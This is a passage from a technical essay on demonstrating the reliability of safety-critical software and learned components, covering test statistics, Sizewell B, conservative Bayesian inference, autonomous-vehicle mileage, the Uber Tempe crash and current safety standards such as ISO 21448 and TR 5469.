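When t equals T, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, a 9% chance of running another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of running another million. An even chance of running a billion hours without failing requires a billion hours of observed failure-free operation first.

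An observer with good reasons to trust the program can start from a more favourable belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a program will survive a million hours but will test it for only 1,000. That person essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before the test starts.

Systems that rarely receive an input are the exception, because tests can supply inputs much faster than they arrive in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that if an input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for their aircraft target. A protection system that goes years without a demand has some of this advantage, but a flight control system does not, because it reads its sensors many times a second.

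### What the calculation assumes

The formula 4.6 ÷ p requires realistic test inputs. In the earlier example, valve Y's noise filter defeats one demand in 2,000 at plant A and one in 20 at plant B. If testers drew 4,600 demands from plant A's mix, the program would have a 10% chance of passing them all. At plant B, with one demand a day, it would then fail within weeks.

The tests must also be independent. Running the same demand 4,600 times counts as one test, and if the program stores data between demands, even varied tests can depend on one another.

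Any change to the system can invalidate earlier results. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes how the energy company EDF tested a device that should raise an alarm when the strain in a structure changes by more than 60 units in 7 seconds. In the first round of tests, the device missed some changes just beyond that limit because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to the nearest 5 seconds. Over 5 seconds, a steady rise of 60 units in 7 seconds would register as only 43. Engineers changed the configuration and ran a new set of tests, which produced no failures.

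EDF ran more than 3,000 tests of this kind. If none fails, that many tests support a PFD of about 1.5×10⁻³ at 99% confidence, provided the inputs are realistic. The EDF inputs were simplified patterns that experts had helped to choose, and about 10% of the tests included a deliberate fault such as a broken wire, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Finally, testers have to notice every failure. For thousands of tests they need an automatic checker, called an oracle. When EDF replaced the controller of a pressure relief valve, it compared the new controller's behaviour with that of a model and the old controller. If a checker misses half of all failures at random, the test has to be twice as long. But if it misses a whole class of failures, such as alarms that come slightly late, no number of tests will reveal those failures.

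Doubts about the simulator and the checker matter more as tests become easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the trustworthiness of the simulator and the checker had become a tighter limit. According to the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*, running the software on simulated hardware could let engineers run huge numbers of tests at once. But if assessors think there is a 5% chance that the checker cannot detect some dangerous failure, more tests cannot remove that doubt.

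Testing is practical when the reliability target is modest. EDF spent roughly £50,000 to £70,000 testing relays that protect motors, and showed with high confidence that their probability of failure on demand was below 10⁻². Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

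### Proven in use

Service history can replace testing if it meets the same conditions. An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 applies the formula to existing software. For SIL 3 at 99% confidence, the supplier needs 4,600 failure-free demands in low-demand mode or 46 million failure-free hours in continuous mode.

Suppose a company has sold 6,000 pressure controllers that run continuously. In one year they accumulate about 53 million hours, apparently enough for SIL 3. But if a third of them run an older version of the software, only 35 million hours count. If some customers restart frozen controllers without reporting it, the company cannot say that those hours were free of failures. The hours also have to come from similar use, because a year at steady pressure shows little about how a controller handles a sudden rise.

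Operating hours provide almost no evidence about a function that acts only on demand. If each of the 6,000 controllers has to shut down a process once in ten years, the fleet receives 600 demands a year and needs nearly eight years to reach 4,600. The company must also record every demand, including those on which everything worked.

The third edition of IEC 61508 revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples. Voting on the new Part 7 closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC. Better explanations could stop suppliers from counting hours that don't qualify, but they wouldn't change the number of hours required, which follows from the mathematics.

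### Sizewell B

The software in Sizewell B's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and identical copies run on four redundant channels. The secondary system that backs it up is hard-wired. Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a British parliamentary record, reports that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

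The inspectorate developed a "special case procedure" for such software. *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992), a conference paper by two of its staff, describes the procedure. In 1991 the inspectorate judged that software which fully met the procedure could support a PFD of about 10⁻⁴, but it did not think available techniques could demonstrate 10⁻⁵. This set a claim limit, which is the highest reliability a safety case may assume, however good the system might really be.

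Littlewood and colleagues explain that assessors also wanted a margin for uncertainty, so analysts varied the software's assumed PFD to see how much the plant's risk depended on it. The plant needed a PFD of only 10⁻³ from the primary system, with 10⁻⁴ from the hard-wired one. The argument for the software combined evidence about the development process and independent checks of the finished product. The purchaser put about as much effort into its own evaluation as the developer had. The study group's 1998 report called recent British experience very expensive for the modest integrity that regulators had accepted.

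In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the UK EPR, a later reactor design, needed a combined PFD of 10⁻⁹ for its protection systems, a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's 10⁻⁷. According to ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, the work on the design included justifying revised reliability figures for each protection system and for the systems combined.

Littlewood and Strigini reject the general limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on software reliability claims that other engineers often credit to them, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect. A protection program with a few lines of code and no operating system can support a stronger claim than an air traffic control network.

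### The probability of perfection

Development rigour supports a claim that a program is perfect more directly than it supports a claim about the program's failure rate. "Perfect" here means that the program has no flaw that could ever cause a dangerous failure, though it may have harmless bugs. A program that matches its specification may still be imperfect if the specification is wrong.

In 1998, Antonia Bertolino and Lorenzo Strigini compared claims about software's failure rate with claims that it is perfect. Their argument matters most for systems with long lives. A fleet of 1,000 airliners flies roughly 100 million hours in 30 years. If testers run its software for 46,000 hours without a failure, they can claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour at 99% confidence, which would still allow up to about 10,000 failures over the fleet's life. But if assessors have good grounds to be 95%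 sure that the software is perfect, there is at least a 95% chance that no flaw in it will cause a dangerous failure, however long the fleet flies.

A failure rate may be just as useful for a system with a short life. A protection system that faces 30 demands in its life has a 97% chance of handling them all without failure if its PFD is 10⁻³.

The difficulty is finding good grounds for the 95%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded on all of its n previous projects. Someone with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability

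(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Ten successes in ten projects give a 92% probability that the next project will succeed, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row. This assumes that the projects were similar and that somebody knows they succeeded. If success means a perfect program, nobody knows, because a program can run for decades before it meets an input that makes it fail. Mathematical proof gives stronger evidence, but people rarely record how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini regretted in 2011 that such data were still missing.

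### One reliable channel and one that may be perfect

Some demands tend to be hard for both of two different channels, so multiplying the channels' failure probabilities can underestimate how often both fail. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of these and on no others. Each channel then has a PFD of 10⁻³. Even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% = 10⁻⁴ of all demands, whereas multiplying the two PFDs gives 10⁻⁶.

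Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that is safe to use. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect. Either can shut the plant down, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. They then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does:

PFD of the system ≤ PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect

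If A has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻³ and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 10⁻⁶. This limit holds even when some demands are harder than others. Whether B contains a flaw was settled before the demand arrived, so A's failure on that demand doesn't change the probability that B is flawed. The calculation already assumes that a flawed B fails on every demand that defeats A.

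This reasoning treats both probabilities as known. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and their doubts about A may go together with doubts about B. Suppose one supplier builds both channels, and the assessors are 90% sure that it is careful:

| Supplier | Chance | PFD of A | Probability that B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Careless | 10% | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
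| Average | | 1.1×10⁻³ | 1.1×10⁻² | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2×10⁻⁵, but the correct figure is the average of the products, which is about eight times higher. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the supplier is careless.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with shared doubts by adding a term C, the probability that something defeats both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement:

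PFD of the system ≤ C + PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, and argue that only high-level causes like this should link the assessors' beliefs about the two channels. The careless supplier seems to be a counterexample. With C at 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 2.2×10⁻⁵, still less than a quarter of the correct figure. Assessors would have to choose a larger C or insist on different suppliers.

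The term C can also dominate the result. At Sizewell B, 10⁻³ for the software and 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired system multiply to the required 10⁻⁷, if the second figure can serve as a probability of imperfection. Adding a C of 10⁻⁵ makes the total about a hundred times higher. Littlewood and Rushby think one could plausibly defend a C as low as 10⁻⁷, but even that would equal the entire target. The product applies only to demands that both systems can handle. A minister told parliament that the secondary system would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989), so for the rarest faults the plant would depend on the software alone.

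A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, replaces the perfect channel with a "quasi-perfect" one, whose PFD can be above zero but must be too small to matter in practice.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines what someone believed before a test with the test's results. The full calculation needs a probability for every possible PFD, which few experts could honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that the expert can defend and assumes the worst case for everything else.

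*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) covers the case where an expert can state only a claim and a level of confidence in it. If the expert is 99% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is at most 10⁻³, the worst case is that the PFD equals 10⁻³ with 99% probability and 1 otherwise. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%. Most of this comes from the 1% of doubt, so more confidence would help more than a stronger claim.

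Testing quickly rules out the worst possibilities. A program with a PFD of 1 would fail the first test. After n passes, the most damaging possibility left is a PFD of roughly 1/n, which is low enough to have escaped the tests and high enough to matter. Suppose the expert can defend only a probability of perfection, θ. If an imperfect program has a PFD of q, the chance that it fails on the next demand after n passes is

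(1 − θ) × q(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Choosing the worst q for each case gives:

| Probability of perfection before testing | Worst case with no tests | After 4,600 passes | After 46,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.1×10⁻⁵ | 6.1×10⁻⁶ |
| 90% | 10% | 8.5×10⁻⁶ | 8.5×10⁻⁷ |
| 99% | 1% | 8.0×10⁻⁷ | 8.0×10⁻⁸ |

An expert who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the system is perfect can still get a useful figure from 4,600 tests. If the expert gives perfection no chance, this version of the method provides no limit, because the worst case then includes being certain that the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is high.

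### Miles without a fatal crash

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, think a perfect learned model is unlikely for any real application because failures are too easy to find. Assessors of an automated car therefore have to start from a belief that the car has a low failure rate rather than that it is perfect.

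The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 2.6 million vehicle hours, or 3.8×10⁻⁷ per hour. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is nearly 400 times stricter, so testing comes much closer to being a practical way to demonstrate safety for road vehicles than for aircraft.

If each death is treated as a separate event, the usual formula gives 4.6 ÷ (1.26×10⁻⁸), or about 365 million, as the number of miles a car must drive without a death to show at 99% confidence that it is at least as safe as this average. At 95% confidence, the number is about 240 million. A fleet that really had 20% fewer deaths per mile than the average would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement at 95% confidence.

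Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the distance. Suppose engineers have some confidence, before the road test, that the car causes at most one death in 10 billion miles. In the worst case, the car has exactly this rate if they are right and a rate just above the human average if they are wrong. The fatality-free distance that raises their confidence in beating the average to 99% is then:

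| Confidence before the road test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 543 million |
| 50% | 368 million |
| 90% | 192 million |
| 99% | None |

If the engineers are 90% confident before the test, the car must drive about half the distance that the usual formula requires. If they are 10% confident, it must drive about 50% more than the formula requires, so using prior beliefs can lengthen the test. If they are 99% confident, they are already sure enough to decide without the road test.

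If the engineers' belief allows a death rate of zero, the worst case is that all their confidence was in zero, which a single death rules out. They can avoid this by stating the lowest rate they consider possible. If that is also one death in 10 billion miles, engineers with 90% confidence need about 580 million miles of driving with one death, compared with 192 million with none.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to the end of September 2025. At the average American death rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is 1.6, and the chance of none is 20%. So this mileage alone could not show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than average, even if they had caused none.

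It is also hard to decide which events in the service record count as failures. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but if assessors exclude the crash for that reason, they should also exclude crashes in which the human driver was blameless from the human average.

Less severe crashes give a clearer result because they happen more often. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. This is strong evidence that the cars reduced injuries in those places, but weaker evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that injure people.

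Some assumptions behind the mileage formula fit a taxi fleet better than others. People rarely overlook a death, so assessors should know about nearly every fatal failure. But the national average covers rural roads, snow and motorways, while the taxis have driven mostly on city streets in mild climates. Waymo also updates its software, and strictly speaking, each version needs its own miles. Pooling miles across versions is reasonable if no update makes the car worse, but assessors need separate evidence of that.

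The starting confidence also needs evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, acknowledge that earlier Bayesian work on self-driving cars did not explain where this confidence should come from. They propose deriving it from tests of the car's learned components. They would measure how often small changes to an input cause a wrong answer, then weight the results by how often each kind of input occurs on the road.

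## Why learned components do not fit the two kinds of failure

When a neural network mislabels an image, nothing has worn out, and its programmers may have made no mistake. Testers can still measure the network's error rate on thousands of images, much as engineers measure the failure rate of thousands of valves.

A classifier might take images from a car's front camera and label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Its chip, memory and wiring fail at random, so engineers can add up their failure rates in FIT as for any other electronics. Its short, repetitive code multiplies and adds arrays of numbers in a fixed order. A programmer can check this code against the mathematical description of the network, and a mistake in it would be an ordinary design flaw.

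Even if the code has no mistakes and the hardware is working, the classifier will still miss some pedestrians because its trained weights produce the wrong output for those images. These misses are generalisation errors, which are wrong outputs on inputs outside the training data.

Pai describes such errors as systematic, because every car with those weights would make the same mistake on the same image. But assessors can only estimate how often the failing images occur, and Bensalem and colleagues treat that rate as equivalent to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) in IEC 61508.

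| | Random hardware failure | Failure from a coding mistake | Generalisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, after replacing the hardware | Right answer | Wrong again | Wrong again |
| Same input, another copy | Usually right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Source of the unpredictability | Decay and disturbance | Which inputs arrive | Which inputs arrive |
| Where engineers find the cause | In a damaged part | In particular lines of code | Rarely in any one place |
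| Failure rate after careful development | Above zero | Possibly zero | Almost always above zero |

A camera hardly ever records the same image twice. A pedestrian's step or a passing shadow can change the classifier's output, so errors on the road look more random than they are. Pai points out that successive images from one camera are not independent, so errors also come in groups. If a classifier missed 1% of pedestrian images independently, it would miss the same person in three given images only one time in a million. But if it misses that 1% because it handles a certain type of coat badly, it may miss someone wearing that coat in every image.

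The finished network in the car is as repeatable as valve Y's program, although training can produce different weights from the same data. Khlaaf refers to the non-deterministic behaviour of learned models, and *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) calls learning algorithms fundamentally stochastic. Both descriptions are true of training, so they do not contradict this account.

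### How training leaves errors

Training searches for weights that make few mistakes on a set of labelled examples. Delseny and colleagues list three ways in which it can fall short:

- The network may be too simple to separate pedestrians from everything else, whatever its weights (approximation error).
- The examples are only a sample of what the car will meet, so the best weights for the sample may not be the best for the road (estimation error).
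- The search may stop at weights that are good but not the best available (optimisation error).

Bensalem and colleagues add the Bayes error, which no classifier working from the same images could avoid because the images are ambiguous. Two people might label a distant figure in the dark differently. More training cannot reduce this error, but better data, such as images from a more sensitive camera, can.

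Some generalisation errors come from plain mistakes, while others remain after competent work. If the developers collected no images of people in wheelchairs, for example, that was a mistake a reviewer could have noticed.

### Assumptions behind development rigour

Reviewers need a specification to compare a design with. Valve Y, for example, must open within 2 seconds at 2.6 bar. A pedestrian classifier has a training set in place of a detailed specification, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki observe in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that such a set is necessarily incomplete. It is incomplete because, according to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), nobody can collect every possible camera image, let alone every combination of image and lidar (laser scanner) reading. Developers have to assume that the network will behave sensibly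 on inputs that fall between its training examples.

More effort might not produce a complete specification. Salay and colleagues suggest that rules can only partly define a category such as "pedestrian" and that people also need examples. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to write down. Developers can still state the top-level requirement to identify pedestrians, specify what the data must contain, and write partial rules. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest rejecting any detected "pedestrian" more than 9 feet tall.

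Traceability means that engineers can follow each requirement to the part of the design that implements it, and back. An engineer can point to the line in valve Y's program that holds the pressure limit, but not to the weights that recognise a wheelchair. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) therefore conclude in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. Even if researchers worked out what one network's parts do, their explanation might not hold after retraining, because slightly different data can rearrange the network's internal structure.

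Developers can still review the code that runs the network, but code review does not work for the weights, which determine nearly all of the network's behaviour. DO-178C allows data files such as configuration tables, but developers must verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible when the data file holds the weights of a large network.

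Code coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network and provides almost no information. The code of a typical image network contains hardly any decisions and performs the same multiplications for every image, so one test can run all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% coverage. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), an analysis of a network that reads airport signs, left out statement coverage for this reason, although level C requires it. Researchers have proposed counting active neurons instead of lines of code. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this helps, because a neuron, unlike a variable, has no clear meaning, so high neuron coverage may be unrelated to safety.

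The last assumption is that developers remove every flaw they find. A programmer who finds "and" in place of "or" can change one word and check what else depends on it. When a network misses a cyclist, developers can add similar images to the training set and train again, but this may change any of the weights. The new network may recognise that cyclist but miss another whom the old one recognised. Bishop's limit on the failure rate, N ÷ (eT), applies to N separate faults that developers fix one by one. Generalisation errors are not separate faults of this kind, so the theorem gives no limit for them.

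Much else in the standards still applies to learned components. Dmitriev and colleagues find that planning, version control, quality assurance and tests against the top-level requirements work as before at any level. They also argue that a learned component can meet every objective at level D if the trained network is treated as a detailed, low-level requirement, because level D does not require checks on those. The argument is valid, but it depends on the fact that level D does not cover the part of the component that is hardest to assess.

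### How many methods still apply

In 2017, Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in the first edition of ISO 26262. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units, the only place they thought manufacturers should use machine learning. About 40% of the 34 did not apply to a learned component at all. For example, the rule against using the same variable name for two purposes has no equivalent in a set of weights. Other techniques needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read the design together. Those that applied unchanged were mostly tests that don't depend on how the component works inside, though engineers can also inject faults into a network by breaking connections or changing weights at random.

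Most of the techniques that were both applicable and highly recommended were for the lower ASILs, so the standard was least useful for the higher ASILs, where its requirements are strictest. Salay and colleagues suggested that ISO should define techniques by their purpose. A rule about variable names, for instance, would become a requirement to use some accepted way of making the component easier to understand.

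That count is now mainly of historical interest, because ISO has revised the standard and researchers have looked beyond the number of methods. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examined every requirement in the software part of ISO 26262, proposed adaptations, and searched for needs that no existing requirement covered. The count also treated all techniques as equally useful, although some, such as code coverage, can be applied to a learned component without revealing anything about it.

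*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) compared standards by the weaknesses of neural networks that they address, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 addressed none of the five weaknesses listed. This gap is more serious than the 40%, because a team could follow every applicable method and still have no evidence of how well its network generalises.

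### When some error is certain

Rigorous development can support a claim that a conventional program is probably perfect, but it can hardly ever support that claim for a learned model. Even an excellent classifier that mislabels only one image in a million would, at ten images a second, have a 99% chance of making at least one error in 128 hours of driving, assuming its errors were independent.

Under Littlewood and Rushby's formula, a complex channel A benefits from being paired with a channel B that may be perfect. If B is a learned component that is certain to make dangerous errors, its probability of imperfection is 1, and the formula shows no benefit from adding it. B may still catch most of A's failures, but engineers would have to show this by measuring how often both fail together.

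The claim might be realistic for a small network with few inputs, if engineers could prove that none of its errors is dangerous. Bensalem and colleagues report that such proof methods can handle only a limited number of neurons or varying inputs. For a large camera network, the usable evidence is a measured error rate.

### Why an error rate belongs to an operating domain

Suppose a pedestrian classifier misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If 2% of the test images come from night driving, its measured miss rate is about 0.2%. With the same weights, the classifier would miss about 2.6% of pedestrians in a taxi that encounters half its pedestrians at night, about 13 times the measured rate.

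Valve Y's program depended on its surroundings in the same way, but training makes the problem worse. The National Academies explain that learning methods reduce the overall error rate by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, so errors increase when rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital that treats mostly military veterans.

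Testers who know the miss rates for day and night can recalculate the overall miss rate for any mixture of the two, but they cannot correct for a dependence they haven't noticed. For example, one network trained to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear. It would have scored well on a test set in which the bears also appeared in snow.

The operating domain also changes over time, as new kinds of vehicle appear on the road. Pai notes that a network's failure probability is constant only while the distribution of its inputs is stable, so a claimed failure rate must specify the period as well as the place it applies to. A car could be designed to drive only within its domain, and it can use satellite positioning to determine whether it is on a motorway. But if it relies on a learned camera system to detect fog, that system will make errors too.

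### Comparing 97% accuracy with 10⁻⁹

A National Academies committee reports that the best computer vision system classifies 97.0% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Safety-critical systems commonly need an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which the committee restates as 99.9999999% accuracy. It concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap on their own.

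The accuracy figure is a share of images, while 10⁻⁹ has no stated unit. In aviation it is a limit per flight hour. The size of the gap depends on the conversion:

| Interpretation | Error rate of a 97% accurate classifier | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per image | 3×10⁻² | 10⁻⁹ | 30 million times |
| Per hour, at ten images a second | 1,080 | 10⁻⁹ | about a trillion times |
| Per demand, with one image deciding each demand | 3×10⁻² | below 10⁻¹ (SIL 1) | None |

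All three rows overstate the problem by counting every wrong label as a dangerous failure. Confusing two breeds of dog is an error on ImageNet, but a car should brake for either. For a car, 10⁻⁹ is also stricter than the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour on random hardware failures.

The 97.0% figure may be too high, because it appears to be a "top-5" score, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. It was also old by 2025, since the committee took it from a 2019 paper. The committee's conclusion still holds for a function that runs continuously, because no plausible correction would remove a factor of a trillion. But the comparison is misleading for a rarely needed function at a low SIL.

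### Functional insufficiency

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. They are caused by two types of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that the developers' description of what the car should do is incomplete or wrong for some situation. A performance insufficiency means that a sensor or algorithm is not capable enough, as when a camera cannot see through fog. The standard excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. It applies to functions that depend on interpreting the car's surroundings, and ISO does not intend it for well-established ones such as airbags.

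Learned components are an obvious source of such hazards, but not the only one. The noise filter in valve Y's program, which ignored fast pressure rises, would be an insufficiency of specification if it were in a car.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system, which was in control at about 45 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what the system recorded:

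| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
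| 1.2 | | Collision imminent |

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the system held back its brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency. The delay gave the system time to check for a false alarm and the human operator time to take over. The operator had been watching a television show on a phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

A random hardware failure does not explain the crash. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and NTSB investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car.

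Design flaws explain much of it. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object while she walked across the road. It also assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could not predict that they would cross unless it kept labelling them as pedestrians and tracked their movement. Both were choices in the system's logic that would have the same effect whenever the same conditions recurred.

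These choices mattered because the system never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. A generalisation error shows up as changing labels when the image changes from moment to moment. Under ISO 21448, this error was a performance insufficiency, and the failure to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks was an insufficiency of specification. Steady, correct labels might have prevented the crash, as might software that kept the tracking record when the label changed. Within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour, or roughly 2 seconds of travel at that speed, so a correct prediction as late as 2.5 seconds before impact could have been early enough.

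The situation was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Those trips are little help in estimating how often the system would fail on such a demand unless someone counted the demands and noted which ones the operators had handled. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which, according to Volvo's simulations, might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

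### Whether it is a separate category

ISO distinguishes functional insufficiencies from the faults covered by ISO 26262. The National Academies similarly distinguish failures from situations that exceed what a working system can do. Bensalem and colleagues say the crucial gap in justifying the use of learned components is the safety of the intended functionality.

But the definition of a systematic failure in ISO 26262 seems to include many of the same events. As Khlaaf quotes it, the definition covers failures with a definite cause that engineers can remove only by changing the design, the documentation or something similar. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). If so, a design change did remove the cause. Salay and colleagues also saw nothing new in how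 learned components fail, because bad training data or a badly chosen network can only produce more wrong outputs, and most software fails by giving a wrong output for some input.

Pai would similarly treat a network that fails when an image is slightly unusual as having an inadequately defined operating domain. Aviation engineers likewise regard conventional software as having inadequate requirements if it cannot cope with abnormal inputs.

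The sceptics have the better case on definitions, because the IEC defines systematic failure so broadly that there is no room for a third category. Even the Bayes error fits the definition if "design" includes the choice of sensors, since a car with a better camera might recognise the figure in the dark.

The distinction is still useful because engineers must handle the two problems differently. A developer who finds a design flaw can normally remove it, and a standard can reasonably require developers to do so. A functional insufficiency may remain even after good work, so someone has to decide how much of it is tolerable and then measure it. Uber needed to correct the discarded tracking record only once, and did so after the crash, but after every retraining it would have to measure again what share of pedestrians its classifier mislabels at night.

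## What current standards require of learned components

The standard a car's developers follow determines how reliably the car must recognise pedestrians at night and whether anyone has to measure that reliability. A standard can set a numerical limit on a learned component's errors, require more rigorous development where errors would do more harm, or restrict the use of learning.

Older standards mostly restrict learning or ignore it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct software faults from SIL 2 upwards, and has no rules for trained networks. Newer documents go further, though two of the most important were still unpublished in mid-November 2026:

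| Document | Status | Numerical target for learned behaviour | Rigour graded by level | Limits on using learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, any industry | Published 2024, guidance only | None | By type of AI and its role, not by SIL | Yes |
| IEC 61508 third edition, any industry | Final vote closed November 2026 | Only the SIL target for the whole function | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 21448, cars | Published 2022 | The developer sets one | No | No |
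| ISO/PAS 8800, cars | Published 2024 | The developer must already have one | No | No |
| UL 4600, automated vehicles | Third edition published 2023 | The developer sets one | No | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983, aviation | Draft | None of its own | Yes | Yes |
| EASA guidance, aviation | Published 2024, rules proposed 2025 | None, but developers must quantify performance | Yes | Yes |

None of the current standards sets an error rate that every learned component must meet. The developer has to choose a rate and justify it, and the standards differ mainly in how much guidance they give for doing so.

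### The three classes in TR 5469

ISO and the IEC published TR 5469 to help developers use AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). As a technical report, TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can claim to comply with it. Ladkin points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that courts may still take such a document as evidence of what the profession considers good practice.

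ISO and the IEC sort AI technology into three classes, depending on whether existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it.

Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. For example, engineers might fit a straight line to plant data to predict how fast a vessel's pressure will rise with its temperature. The slope comes from data, but an engineer can compare it with the known physics and work out what the formula will predict at every temperature. TR 5469 puts simple formulas with hand-set values in this class, and also allows formulas with values learned from data once engineers have analysed and verified those values.

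For class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can find additional methods for the rest. A network that monitors a pump room through a fixed camera and shuts off the fuel when it detects flames would probably fall into this class. Existing standards cover the computer, the code and the fuel valve, but nobody can review the network's weights. Because the room is closed and its lighting is known, developers can list the kinds of fire that could start there and film test fires. They can then freeze the weights and measure how many of those fires the network misses.

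ISO and the IEC knew of no suitable methods for class III when they published the report. A network that decided when to shut down an entire refinery and kept retraining itself on new data would probably belong to this class. Nobody could list all the conditions it had to handle, and tests done before it retrained would show little about how it would behave afterward.

The line between classes II and III depends on which methods exist, so a network can move from III to II as researchers develop better ones. The classification can also be disputed, so a developer who claims class II has to show that the chosen methods reduce the risk enough.

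Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. The software libraries that multiply a network's arrays can be class I, because programmers can review them like any other code, while the trained model they run is more likely to be class II or III.

### Where each class may be used

The second part of the scheme is the role that AI plays:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
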